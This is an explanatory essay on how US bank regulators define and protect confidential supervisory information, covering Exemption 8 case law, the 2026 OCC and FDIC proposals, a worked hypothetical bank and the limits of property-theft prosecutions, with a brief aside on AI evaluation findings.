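# Confidential supervisory information in banking, and whether AI evaluation findings should be treated the same way

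## What bank examiners produce and why it is kept secret

Government examiners regularly inspect commercial banks in the United States and keep most of their findings from the public. A bank may read the examiners' conclusions about it, but may not share them with investors, business partners or the press unless its regulator gives permission or a rule makes an exception. Bankers and regulators call this material confidential supervisory information (CSI). The term roughly covers nonpublic information that a bank regulator creates or obtains through supervision, along with anything that would reveal it. Regulators claim CSI as their property, including copies in a bank's files. The practice of keeping it confidential is older than the statute that now supports it, and in 2026 two agencies proposed to loosen the restrictions.

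### Who examines a bank, and how

Three federal agencies divide the work of examining banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, examines state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, examines state-chartered banks outside the System. State regulators examine state-chartered banks too, so many banks have two examiners. *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline* (Mathewson, 1986) described this division, and it still holds. However, the Federal Reserve is reorganizing its bank supervision to run through five regions instead of its 12 Reserve Bank districts, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in October.

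The size of an examination team depends on the size of the bank and its reputation for trouble. By Mathewson's account, the team can see whatever records it asks for. It reviews lending, trust business, internal controls, data processing, security and personnel practices, looks into affiliated companies, and interviews both officers and ordinary staff. If the bank will not cooperate, the examiners can question its people under oath and issue subpoenas. They do not verify individual transactions as an auditor would, or follow a paper trail outside the bank. They form their view largely from the bank's own records and what its employees tell them, and the case for secrecy depends heavily on this.

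Examiners return sooner to banks in worse condition. In the 1980s a bank with good marks could go three years between visits, while one with the worst marks could expect a visit every 12 months. Under an interim rule that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the other two agencies in 2026, certain institutions with less than $6 billion in assets can qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months. Between visits, banks file quarterly statements of their income and balance sheet, known as call reports, whose contents are mostly public. In July 2026 the agencies said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it on the bank's premises, and would notify banks of a data compromise within 72 hours (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*).

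### What comes out of an examination

The main product is the report of examination, which gives a bank the examiners' findings, criticisms and ratings. According to *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, the report evaluates the bank's loans and the strength of its management and points out what needs correcting. It often includes preliminary analysis and commentary because it is meant to get managers to look at a problem quickly. Some agencies at that time spoke of an "open" portion, which went to the bank on condition that it stay there, and a "closed" portion of supporting material, which the agency kept.

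The report of examination contains the bank's CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (performance well above average) to 5 (critical deficiencies). The letters stand for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet demands for payment) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component and the bank as a whole. Most of the report would baffle an outsider, but anyone can understand a 5, so the rating would do the most damage if it leaked.

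Examiners also issue matters requiring attention, which are written criticisms that the agency tells the bank to correct, short of a formal order. They vary widely in seriousness, but all are equally confidential. In June 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told a House committee that the Fed had reviewed its outstanding matters and found that many past criticisms concerned "procedural or documentation deficiencies" (Starling Insights, *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities*, 2026).

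If persuasion fails, the agency can take formal measures. It can order a bank to cease a practice, remove its officers, impose fines, end its deposit insurance or revoke its charter. The secrecy largely stops at this stage, because the law requires the agencies to publish final orders. OCC (2026), the agency's proposal for new disclosure rules, gives the example of a consent order, which is an order the bank agrees to. The draft is confidential until both sides have signed it, and then the order is public. Outsiders therefore tend to learn of a bank's trouble with its regulator only after the private stages have failed.

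### The argument from candour

Regulators and bankers have long given two main reasons for keeping this private. One concerns what people say to each other during an examination.

Bank managers know things that the bank's files do not show, such as which large borrower is running out of money. Examiners want to hear this early, but managers will volunteer it only if they are confident that it will go no further than the agency. Confidentiality also lets examiners write down a suspicion before they have proof, because they are writing for readers who can fix the problem. If both expected publication, managers would answer only the questions they were asked, and examiners would soften their criticism or wait until they were certain. The agency would then learn of weaknesses later, when they cost more to repair.

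In 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that bank managers must be "open and forthcoming" and examiners must be "frank in expressing their concerns" (quoted in Epstein, Scheffel and Vlietstra, 2016, *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege*). The Treasury had made a similar argument to another court in 1955, warning that bank managers would become reluctant to give the Comptroller the information he wanted if a judge could order a report into evidence.

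Examiners have a legal right to the bank's records and can question its staff under oath, so it is not clear why they need goodwill. The best reply is that these powers get them documents and answers to the questions they think to ask, but not warnings about things they haven't noticed. Examiners who neither verify transactions nor look outside the bank depend on such warnings. This seems right, but it shows only that secrecy adds something to the legal powers. How much it adds is hard to know, and the people who vouch for it are mostly regulators and the banks they supervise. The argument that secrecy lets examiners write bluntly is stronger, because subpoena power cannot make an official do that.

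### The argument from runs

The other reason for secrecy is the risk of a run. Mathewson defines a run as a withdrawal of funds by depositors at an unusually high frequency over a very short time. Banks are exposed to runs because they lend out most of the money they take in and hold only a little of it as cash.

Suppose an agency publishes a bank's rating of 4. Depositors cannot tell whether the bank's problems can be fixed, but they know that whoever withdraws first gets paid in full. So many withdraw that the bank has to sell loans and securities quickly, at a loss. A bank that might have recovered in a year fails in a week, partly because the rating was published. Depositors elsewhere then start to wonder whether their own banks are safe. ACUS listed milder harms, in which the bank survives but pays more for funding or finds credit harder to get.

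A false newspaper report can be enough to start a bank run. Mathewson takes an example from a 1908 law journal, in which a newspaper reported that an employee of a reputable New York bank had absconded with a large sum and that accountants were working secretly at night to measure the theft. The employee was actually on sick leave, and the "accountants" were workmen repairing the fixtures. Depositors ran on the bank anyway, though it survived. True information can also start a run, and Mathewson gives the example of the Depression-era government lender that published the names of banks borrowing from it.

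This argument rests on a low opinion of the public's judgement. The Treasury's 1955 statement said openly that readers would misunderstand examination reports through "inability to evaluate the relative importance of the matters criticized". Mathewson called the approach paternalistic. *Full Disclosure, Market Discipline, and Risk Taking*, a 1991 paper by Doty, Mahaffey and Goldstein, three lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that polices disclosure to investors, went further. It argued that shielding banks from market discipline had weakened the banking system, and that banks should disclose their condition as other public companies do. In its view, investors and large depositors would respond if they could see a bank taking risks, which would give managers a reason to be careful before the examiners arrived.

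Deposit insurance complicates both positions, because insured depositors have little reason either to run or to study a bank's rating. Doty and colleagues cited an official estimate that uninsured deposits and other liabilities funded about 40% of the assets of all US banks, and took this as evidence that disclosure would have a large, sophisticated audience. But the holders of those liabilities are also the most likely to withdraw their money, so the figure supports secrecy about as much as it supports disclosure.

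ACUS recorded a third, much less contentious reason for secrecy. Examiners review samples of individual loans, so their reports can expose the finances of the bank's customers. Redaction solves much of this problem, so this reason matters less in the debate over keeping whole reports secret.

### From custom to statute

The secrecy began as agency practice. In his 1955 affidavit, the acting Treasury Secretary could cite only the Comptroller's "long established policy" of treating examination reports as confidential. When Congress's auditors wanted to study the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks in the 1970s, the Federal Reserve (1976) cited its own "long tradition of maintaining rigid confidentiality". Some of its governors could not accept even the carefully limited access that the others agreed to.

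At first, general law gave the agencies broad discretion to withhold records. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency could hold back a record "for good cause found" and had to show official records only to persons "properly and directly concerned". The House Committee on Government Operations' *Clarifying and Protecting the Right of the Public to Information* (1966) argued that officials had turned this public information law into an excuse for withholding. That year Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which made disclosure the default. Anyone could ask for a record, the agency had to justify a refusal, and a court could order the record's release.

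That threatened the secrecy of examination reports, and the bank regulators told Congress so. In 1964 Robert Bloom, chief counsel to the Comptroller, gave a Senate subcommittee both classic arguments for secrecy. He said that detailed information about a bank could cause unwarranted runs in the hands of "an unsophisticated public", and that disclosure would make bankers "most reluctant to cooperate with our examiners". The American Bankers Association added that many statements in the reports were only preliminary.

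Congress responded with Exemption 8, which covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that an agency supervising financial institutions prepares, commissions or uses. ACUS noted that only one other FOIA exemption, for data about wells, is specific to an industry. The House report discussed Exemption 8 in a single sentence, which mentioned the "security and integrity of financial institutions" and the great harm that indiscriminate disclosure could do, but not candour.

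Candour became a reason for secrecy through a court case in which the fear of bank runs had little relevance. In 1976 Consumers Union, a nonprofit that advises shoppers, learned that the Comptroller's examiners had found many New England national banks violating the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law. It requested the documents, arguing that Exemption 8 protected only findings about a bank's solvency, which these were not. The D.C. Circuit's *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. John G. Heimann* (1978) rejected the claim. The court said the exemption existed primarily to prevent runs and secondarily to protect relations between banks and supervisors, and held that the words of the statute covered bank examinations of any type.

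The court also said that releasing consumer findings could set off a run, but it offered little support for this, and candour better explains the result. Chief Judge Wright, concurring, thought the legislative history inconclusive and the outcome questionable, but he agreed with the majority on the text. He reasoned that Congress had written a provision that depends on the nature and source of a document, not on the likely consequences of releasing it. Later courts have followed that broad reading and, according to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, consistently cite the same two purposes.

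Exemption 8 permits an agency to refuse a request from the public but does not require it to, and it places no duty on the bank. Doty and colleagues, following Mathewson, stressed that Congress never ordered the wider system of confidential supervision. The rules that stop a bank from talking about its own examination are regulations, which the agencies wrote and can rewrite.

### The rules in force and the 2026 proposals

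Each agency has its own set, in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

| Agency | Rule in force | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 12 CFR 261 | None open for comment in mid-November 2026 |
| OCC | 12 CFR 4 | Published 5 August 2026; comments due 5 October |
| FDIC | 12 CFR 309 | Approved 25 June 2026, published 30 June; comments due 5 October |

All three agencies restrict banks' disclosure of supervisory information. OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), the bulletin that announced the OCC's proposal, says that under the current rule a bank may disclose nonpublic OCC information only with the agency's prior approval, subject to specified exceptions. A bank under the FDIC generally needs approval too. It must apply in writing and show good cause, and the FDIC answers within 20 working days, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure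 Rules* (2026), a law firm's note. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory and Confidential Information (Treatment and Communication)* page refers banks to part 261 for its limited-release procedures.

Both proposals would let banks share more without asking first. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Disclosure of Information* (2026) would allow banks to disclose information to affiliates, lawyers, auditors and other service providers under certain conditions. The OCC would define CSI as a distinct part of its nonpublic information and list six situations in which a bank could disclose it without approval. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) explains that the FDIC later extended its comment deadline to the same day as the OCC's. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Each agency's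 existing regulation binds the banks it supervises until it does.

In its proposal, the OCC still argues that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers, lead to runs and discourage communication between banks and examiners. But it says the present rule gives confidentiality too much weight against a bank's business needs and the public's ability to hold the agency to account.

Bowman was more critical in January 2026. She called the definition of CSI "vague and overbroad", warned that secrecy could shield abusive supervision, and said that the Federal Reserve was reviewing its own rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). Ten months later, the Federal Reserve's list of proposals open for comment included none on CSI. The bankers' association has asked the regulators to coordinate so that banks do not face conflicting disclosure requirements.

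Governments now also test AI models and reach judgements about a company's product that the company may not want others to see, so someone has to decide who may disclose them. Bank supervision has detailed rules for this, but the two justifications for those rules depend on how bankers talk to examiners and how depositors react to bad news. AI testing may have no close equivalent of either.

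## Deciding whether a document is covered

A bank employee who wants to send a document outside the bank must first decide whether the confidentiality rules apply to it. They clearly apply to a report of examination. Most of a bank's documents are harder to classify, because the bank wrote them for its own use and only some touch on what examiners think. The Federal Reserve has the most detailed definition of the three agencies. When it revised its rule in 2020, it looked for ways to match the other agencies' definitions but found those definitions too general for its needs (Federal Reserve Board, 2020).

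### The Federal Reserve's definition, phrase by phrase

*Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020) defines CSI in section 261.2(b) of title 12 as "nonpublic information" that falls within Exemption 8, the FOIA exemption for bank examination records. A statute about what an agency may withhold from the public therefore helps determine what a bank may say about itself. Information stays nonpublic until the Federal Reserve itself discloses it, so a bank is not free to confirm its rating just because a newspaper has printed it.

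CSI includes information "created or obtained in furtherance of" the Federal Reserve's supervisory, investigatory or enforcement activities. Under this wording, coverage depends on why the agency has the information, not how sensitive it is, so an examiner's praise is covered as much as an examiner's criticism. "Created" covers what examiners write, and "obtained" covers what they collect, including records the bank wrote years before the examination. The information must relate to a "supervised financial institution", which includes banks, holding companies, the US branches of foreign banks, and any other entity or service that the Federal Reserve can examine.

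The definition then adds "any information derived from or related to such information". A manager's one-page summary of an examination report is derived from it, and so is a chart that counts the report's criticisms by department. "Related to" is much looser. One commenter on the draft rule called the phrase vague and potentially overbroad. The Federal Reserve kept it, replying that the phrase had always been in its definition and that it knew of no problems in practice. That reply isn't very reassuring, because a bank that is unsure will often stay silent, and the Federal Reserve would never hear about it.

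The last part of the definition covers "any portion of a document in the possession of any person" that contains CSI or would reveal it. Because the clause applies to portions, one quoted sentence does not make a 60-page document confidential, and the bank can usually cut the sentence and share the rest. The clause also applies to any person's documents, so a law firm's letter or a consultant's slides can contain CSI. The words "would reveal" cover text that never mentions examiners. For example, if a bank tells a landlord that it can't open new branches until it finishes "the current corrective program", an experienced reader could infer a bad examination. The draft had also covered text that "refers to" CSI, but the Federal Reserve dropped those words as unnecessary after a commenter called them vague.

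Another commenter wanted a far narrower rule, covering only information that the public was likely to misjudge and that the Federal Reserve had clearly marked as confidential. The Federal Reserve refused, saying that this would conflict with Exemption 8 and with the need for candour between banks and examiners, and that there was no objective way to tell what the public could evaluate. A bank therefore cannot rely on a stamp, or the lack of one, to tell whether a page is CSI. The Federal Reserve observed that a court judging whether a document is confidential looks at its contents, not at what the agency calls it.

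### Documents a bank writes for itself

The word "obtained", read literally, could cover a bank's entire archive, since examiners can ask for any record. Several commenters raised this problem, and the Federal Reserve agreed that its draft was unclear. The final rule excludes documents that a bank prepares, or has someone else prepare, for its own business purposes, provided they are in the bank's possession and don't include CSI. The Federal Reserve's copy of the same document is still CSI.

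The same document can therefore be confidential in one place and not in another. The OCC uses a business plan as an example when it explains a similar exclusion in its 2026 proposal. A bank writes the plan for its own use and saves it on its own computers. If the bank later gives examiners a copy in connection with their supervision, that copy is CSI, but the plan on the bank's computers is not, and the bank can still show it to a lender or an investor.

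The agency's copy is confidential because a competitor could otherwise try to get the plan from the regulator through FOIA, and the agency's collection of documents would reveal what its examiners had been looking into. The bank's own copy is not confidential because the bank would otherwise lose control of its records by cooperating, which would give it good reason to hand over as little as possible.

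However, the exclusion applies only to the plan. The examiners' email asking for it is supervisory correspondence, which the Federal Reserve's definition lists as an example of CSI. So the bank may share the plan, but not the fact that examiners asked to see it.

Coverage is harder to decide when an examination leads a bank to write something new. Suppose examiners criticise a bank's passwords, and its technology department then issues a stricter password policy that does not mention the examiners. One commenter asked the Federal Reserve to clarify whether "business as usual" documents of this kind are created "in furtherance of" supervision. The Federal Reserve declined because such documents vary so much, and left banks to settle the question with their supervisors case by case.

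### How broadly courts read Exemption 8

All three agencies tie their definitions to what FOIA lets them withhold, so court rulings on Exemption 8 matter to banks as well as to people who request records. In *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. John G. Heimann*, the 1978 case about lending violations at New England banks, the consumer group reasonably argued that Congress could hardly have had reports on Truth in Lending Act compliance in mind when it wrote the exemption, because the Act did not yet exist.

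The D.C. Circuit held that the exemption covered the reports anyway. The court said that judges should not subvert a "particularly broad, all-inclusive definition" that Congress has deliberately written. The Department of Justice quotes this passage in its FOIA guide.

Two years later, in *Gregory v. FDIC* (1980), the same court applied the exemption to examination records of a bank that had closed. The court reasoned that protecting the records would still encourage frank cooperation between bankers and examiners, even though a closed bank cannot suffer a run. Managers of a struggling bank might say less if they expected the examiners' reports to become public once it failed. The court treated the protection as absolute, whatever the circumstances in which the agency had prepared or received a report.

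In *Public Citizen v. Farm Credit Administration* (1991), the D.C. Circuit held that the exemption applied to reports on a cooperative bank that the agency examined but did not regulate. The statute requires the agency to be one that regulates or supervises financial institutions, and the court declined to add a requirement that it regulate the particular institution in the report.

In each of these cases, the court gave more weight to the words of the exemption than to an argument that secrecy would serve little purpose in that case. A 2014 trial court ruling, *Williams & Connolly v. OCC*, went further. According to the OCC's proposal, which cites the case, the court found that the words "related to" cast "a wide net" over any document logically connected to an examination, operating or condition report.

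The exemption has limits. According to a Department of Justice summary, the judge in *McKinley v. FDIC* (2010) found that the FDIC had not justified withholding its board's minutes and staff memoranda. The agency had not explained whether the documents contained or drew on an examination report, or what specific information they held about financial institutions. In *Forest Guardians* (2001), a federal court in New Mexico ruled that the exemption does not cover everything that banks accumulate.

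The institution must also qualify as a "financial institution", the first requirement in *Exemption 8*, a guide to the provision by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Department of Justice recounts an early ruling that securities exchanges and broker-dealers did not qualify. But Congress has since made clear that the Securities and Exchange Commission counts as a financial regulator under the exemption, as Judge Tatel noted in a later appeal.

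These limits do little to help a bank. In all the leading cases, an outsider wanted records that an agency refused to release. None involved a bank that wanted to discuss its own examination, yet the definition of CSI applies the same broad reading to banks. FOIA requesters also have a safeguard that banks lack. Under its own rules, the Federal Reserve will withhold a record from them only if the law prohibits disclosure or if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The definition of CSI does not mention harm, so an outsider who requests a harmless old examination letter may have a better argument for getting it than the bank has for releasing its own copy.

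### The OCC's and the FDIC's definitions

Until the OCC and the FDIC finish their 2026 rulemakings, their older definitions apply. The OCC's current rule protects "non-public OCC information", which broadly means any record that the agency may withhold under FOIA. Its examples include reports of examination, supervisory correspondence, enforcement records, and confidential OCC information in a third party's files. People in banking call much of this CSI, but the rule does not treat CSI as a separate category. The FDIC's current rule protects "exempt records". According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026), the agency's proposal would replace most of those provisions with rules on "confidential information".

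The two proposals would move closer to the Federal Reserve's approach without matching it.

| | Federal Reserve, in force | OCC, proposed | FDIC, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Confidential supervisory information | Confidential supervisory information, a subset of non-public OCC information | Confidential information |
| FOIA exemption | Exemption 8 | Exemption 8, or Exemption 5 in connection with the bank examination privilege | Any exemption |
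| Other people's documents | Any portion that contains or would reveal CSI | CSI remains CSI in anyone's records | Any information derived from or related to the FDIC's exempt information |
| When a bank's own document falls outside | The bank prepared it for its own business, holds it, and has put no CSI in it | The bank prepared it for its own business and holds it, did not prepare it for a listed agency in response to supervision or enforcement, and has put no supervisory feedback in it | The bank prepared it for its own business and holds it |
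| Final orders that must be public | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The OCC's definition would be in section 4.12(b). Its first paragraph relies on two FOIA exemptions. Exemption 5 protects privileged memoranda within and between agencies, and the OCC would use it where the bank examination privilege applies, the court-made rule that helps agencies keep examiners' opinions out of litigation. The second paragraph gives four examples of CSI:

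- records that the OCC creates or obtains in carrying out its responsibilities
- records that it compiles for enforcement
- reports of examination, supervisory correspondence, investigatory files and internal agency memoranda, whoever holds them
- sworn testimony by current or former OCC staff about what they learned on the job

The third paragraph excludes information that a bank creates or collects for its own business. The exclusion does not apply if the bank prepared the information for the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in response to their supervision or enforcement. It also does not apply to feedback from those agencies, information about their enforcement activities, or a summary of either. The OCC included the other agencies because one document often responds to several of them, and it has asked whether to add more, such as the Securities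 and Exchange Commission.

By separating out CSI, the OCC would also relax its control over its other non-public information. For instance, confidential details of the agency's own finances would not be CSI, so someone who received them could share them unless the OCC had forbidden it. The OCC might still be able to withhold a bank's business plan from the public under another exemption, but the bank would be free to disclose it.

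The OCC's draft almost settles whether "business as usual" documents are CSI, a question the Federal Reserve left open. A password policy that a bank's technology department writes for its own staff is not prepared for a regulator, so it would not be CSI under the proposed wording. But the OCC also says it wants to cover information that a bank creates "in connection with" the agencies' regulatory or supervisory activities, a phrase that could easily include the policy. The OCC should clarify in the final rule which it means.

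The FDIC's proposed definition is broader. *Disclosure of Information* (2026), the published version of the proposal, would cover any FDIC information that is exempt from disclosure under FOIA. This includes information about consumer complaints and the resolution of failing banks, as well as supervision and enforcement.

As the proposal describes it, the FDIC's exclusion for a bank's own documents lacks the Federal Reserve's condition that the document contain no CSI. Taken literally, the exclusion would apply to board minutes that quote a report of examination, because the bank wrote the minutes for its own purposes and keeps them in its own files. The FDIC can hardly intend this, since the same definition covers anything derived from its records. It can still fix the wording. One of the proposal's 30 specific questions to the public is whether this definition should be broader or narrower,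 according to *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

A bank must also check which agency's information a document contains, not just which agency supervises the bank. The FDIC's proposed rule would apply to FDIC information held by any insured bank, including one whose main regulator is the OCC. It would not permit the bank to disclose another agency's information. If a document contains information belonging to two agencies, the bank would have to satisfy both sets of rules. The FDIC has asked whether it should say more about such cases.

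*FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), by Simpson Thacher, a law firm that advises banks, says the OCC's new exclusion helps in straightforward cases. But it questions whether either agency's version makes it much clearer which internal documents are covered when they discuss regulatory or compliance issues.

That doubt seems justified. Suppose a compliance officer discovers in March that her bank has been miscalculating a loan fee. Examiners find the same error in May, and their findings may shape the memo she writes in June about how to repay customers. None of the three definitions explains how to separate what the bank already knew from what the examiners told it. Under the Federal Reserve's "related to" wording, the whole memo could be CSI. Under the OCC's draft, much of it might not be, provided that she wrote it for her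 own managers and left out the examiners' views.

### Six documents from one bank

Alder Creek is a hypothetical state-chartered bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System, so the Federal Reserve's current rule applies to its examination. Examiners have criticised how the bank controls access to its customer database. The bank has six documents that relate to the problem, and someone outside the bank has asked to see them.

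| Document | Is the bank's copy CSI? | What decides it in 12 CFR 261.2(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Report of examination | Yes | (b)(1): reports of examination are a listed example |
| Board minutes that quote the report | The passages that quote or reveal it | (b)(1): "any portion of a document" |
| Remediation plan sent to examiners | Yes | (b)(1): supervisory correspondence, and text that "would reveal" the findings |
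| Security audit from the previous year | No | (b)(2)(i): the bank's own business purposes |
| Consultant's memo on fixing the problem | The passages that reveal the findings | (b)(1): a document held by "any person" |
| Final order that the law requires to be public | No | (b)(2)(ii): published orders |

If the secretary deletes the quotation from the minutes but leaves the heading "Response to criticism of database access", the heading still reveals what the quotation said. The bank can share the parts of the minutes about the dividend or the new office because they are not CSI.

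The remediation plan repeats each criticism and gives a date for fixing it, so it is clearly CSI. But suppose Alder Creek wants to send a software supplier only the plan's work schedule, which calls for a new login system by October and does not mention examiners. Whether the schedule is also CSI is close to the "business as usual" question that the Federal Reserve chose not to answer, so Alder Creek should ask its supervisors before sending it.

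The audit is easier to classify, even though it may be more embarrassing. An outside firm wrote it for the bank a year before the examination and found the same weakness. The bank can give it to the supplier even though the examiners have a copy and may have relied on it. But the bank cannot add a covering note saying that the examiners agreed.

Whether the consultant's memo is covered depends largely on how the consultant worked. A memo that lists seven weaknesses in the same order and almost the same words as the report of examination reveals the report's contents, even if it never names the report. If the consultant tested the database independently and described the results, the bank has a good argument that the memo is its own business document, though the words "related to" leave some doubt.

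Publishing the order lifts confidentiality only from the order itself. Alder Creek may discuss what the order says, but the report of examination behind it remains CSI, and so do the letters in which the bank and its regulator negotiated the terms.

The OCC's proposed definition would mostly give the same results if Alder Creek were a national bank. It would make the remediation plan a clearer case, because the bank prepared the plan for the agency in response to supervision. The quoted passages in the minutes would count as supervisory feedback.

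### Over-marking and accidental disclosure

Banks can treat too much as CSI or too little. Over-marking usually starts with a reasonable-sounding rule of thumb, such as marking as CSI every file that examiners have seen, or every document on a subject they have raised. Alder Creek would make this mistake if it treated the old security audit as CSI and withheld it because the Federal Reserve had a copy. The supplier hired to repair the database would then have to work without the best description of the problem.

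The OCC says it has seen excessive caution among the banks it supervises. It believes that the broad definition in its current rule and a reference to criminal penalties have made banks reluctant to judge for themselves what the rule covers, and even to ask for permission to disclose. Banks and others have also told the three agencies that the current framework makes it hard to address supervisors' concerns and hurts partnerships with other firms, particularly for community banks.

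Accidental disclosure tends to happen through documents that nobody thinks of as examination records. An employee copies a paragraph from an internal summary into a sales presentation. Someone exports a list of technology problems to a spreadsheet, which drops the confidentiality notice but keeps a column of examiners' comments. A manager tells a prospective partner that the examiners were happy with the bank's controls. That last disclosure is easy to miss because the news is good, but the definition covers favourable findings too.

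Over-marking is probably the more persistent error, because a bank that wrongly discloses CSI may have to answer to its regulator, while a bank that needlessly withholds its own audit rarely has to explain why. Clearer definitions would help, but banks can already reduce both errors by keeping the examiners' views in separate documents from their own analysis. Alder Creek's technology staff could then describe the database problem from their own tests and send that description to the supplier without first removing material from a report of examination.

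## Who owns the findings, and what follows a leak

Under section 261.20(a) of the Federal Reserve's rule in the eCFR, all CSI "remains the property of the Board". Unless the rule makes an exception, nobody may use CSI for an unauthorised purpose, or disclose it without written permission from the Federal Reserve's General Counsel.

### What ownership adds

The property claim is meant to bind everyone who later gets hold of the information, including anyone who "otherwise possesses" it without the Federal Reserve's consent, whereas an ordinary promise of confidentiality binds only the people who made it. Suppose that Alder Creek, the hypothetical bank, gives its report of examination to a lawyer, who leaves a copy on a train, where a reporter finds it. She has no contract with the bank and no dealings with the Federal Reserve, but under the rule she would still need the General Counsel's permission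 to quote the report.

Owners can normally ask for their property back, but section 261.20 does not expressly give the Federal Reserve that right. It does let the Federal Reserve add conditions on how people use and disclose the information. The OCC also claims its nonpublic information as property under its current rule, and it proposes to add an express power to recover it. If the OCC found someone disclosing the information for a purpose outside the rule, it could order that person to stop using it and to return or destroy it.

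The agencies hardly need to claim ownership of the information to punish a bank, because they can fine the bank or remove its officers for breaking a regulation. They have no such power over outsiders such as the reporter, so the government needs a law that applies to everyone. The OCC's rule has long cited the law against stealing government property.

### Whether anyone can steal an examination finding

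Section 641 of title 18, the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to steal any "record, voucher, money, or thing of value of the United States", or to "convert" it, which means knowingly treating it as one's own. Keeping such property while knowing that someone else stole it is also a crime. An OCC table of criminal penalties connected with its rules lists a maximum of 10 years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less.

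This law fits information awkwardly. Someone who copies a file from an examiner's laptop, unlike someone who steals the laptop, deprives the agency only of the file's secrecy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that losing secrecy could count as losing property, at least for a business. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter had schemed with others to trade shares on what the newspaper was about to publish, and the Court ruled that he had taken the paper's property. Lower courts applied the same reasoning to government secrets for decades.

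That changed with *United States v. Blaszczak*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, decided in December 2022. An official at the agency that runs Medicare had told David Blaszczak, a former colleague who advised hedge funds, about planned changes to its payment rates for certain treatments. Blaszczak told his clients, who bet against the shares of companies that stood to lose. A jury convicted the official, Blaszczak and two hedge fund partners of converting government property, among other crimes, and the Second Circuit first upheld the verdicts in 2019.

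Then the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States* (2020), about New Jersey officials who had closed access lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor. The Court held that they had corruptly changed a regulatory decision but had not tried to take anyone's property. The Justice Department concluded that most of its convictions in *Blaszczak* could no longer stand. It told the Second Circuit that confidential government information typically counts as property under the fraud laws only if it has economic value to the agency that holds it, and that a related test applied to section 641.

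The Second Circuit agreed, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that a newspaper loses something it could have sold when a story leaks, but the Medicare agency sells nothing. After the leak, the agency could still adopt the rates it had planned, change them, or announce them on another day. The court therefore called the information "regulatory in character" and held that it was not a thing of value that anyone could convert.

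The majority left open the possibility that some government secrets could count as a thing of value. In a 1979 case, *United States v. Girard*, the same court had held that the names of drug informants were a thing of value to the Drug Enforcement Administration. If the names leaked, suspects could hide evidence or flee, and the informants would be in danger.

The Federal Reserve does not sell its examination reports, so they have no more commercial value to it than the Medicare rates had to the Medicare agency. But a leak could lead bankers to tell examiners less, which would damage supervision much as a leaked list of informants damages an investigation.

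The best evidence of how the Justice Department would treat CSI is another prosecution that the Second Circuit described. A defendant named Aytes took from the FDIC paper and electronic copies of plans for liquidating four banks in a severe crisis. A jury found her guilty under section 641 in 2018, the trial judge acquitted her in 2019, and the government appealed. It dropped the appeal in April 2021 because the Solicitor General, who decides the government's position in such appeals, saw no meaningful difference between her case and *Blaszczak*. If prosecutors will not treat copied plans for liquidating a bank as stolen property, they are unlikely to treat a copied report of examination that way.

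Donna Nagy, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the Justice Department and the Second Circuit got this wrong. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud*, she relies on *Kousisis v. United States*, a May 2025 decision about contractors who lied to win state construction work. The Supreme Court held that wire fraud does not require the victim to lose money, and that *Kelly* applies only when interference with regulation is the object of the scheme. Blaszczak's clients did not want to change the Medicare rates. They made more than $5 million by knowing the rates early, and a change to the planned rates could have ruined the trade. Judge Richard Sullivan, dissenting in *Blaszczak*, had drawn the same distinction between altering a decision and obtaining information about it.

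Nagy makes a strong case that the Second Circuit read too much into *Kelly*. *Kousisis* is less helpful on whether a regulator's secret is property, because the contractors in that case sought money, which clearly is property. The government did not retry Blaszczak, and by the end of 2023 the court had dismissed all the charges.

Section 261.20 still applies. *Blaszczak* interprets criminal statutes, binds lower courts in only three states, and does not concern the banking agencies' power to write rules for banks. But the decision suggests that the phrase "property of the Board" is a much weaker threat to the reporter with the lost report than it sounds.

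### The OCC's narrower claim

The OCC has accepted the Justice Department's view. In footnote 9 of its 2026 proposal, it cites *Kelly* and *Blaszczak* and quotes two filings from *Blaszczak*, including the brief in which the department changed its position. The footnote does not mention *Kousisis*, which the Supreme Court decided more than a year earlier. The OCC should address that case in its final rule, even if it reaches the same conclusion.

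Under proposed section 4.13(d), the OCC would own nonpublic information in its possession. It would own nonpublic information held by someone else only to the extent that the rule restricts the holder from disclosing it further.

Suppose the OCC sends a national bank its report of examination. The proposal would let the bank show the report to an affiliate but not to the public. The OCC's property interest in the bank's copy would amount to the ability to stop disclosures that the rule still forbids. If the report leaked, the OCC would keep that interest, and a person who obtained the report without authority would not be allowed to copy it or pass it on. The bank's own business plan, stored on the bank's computers, would not be OCC property.

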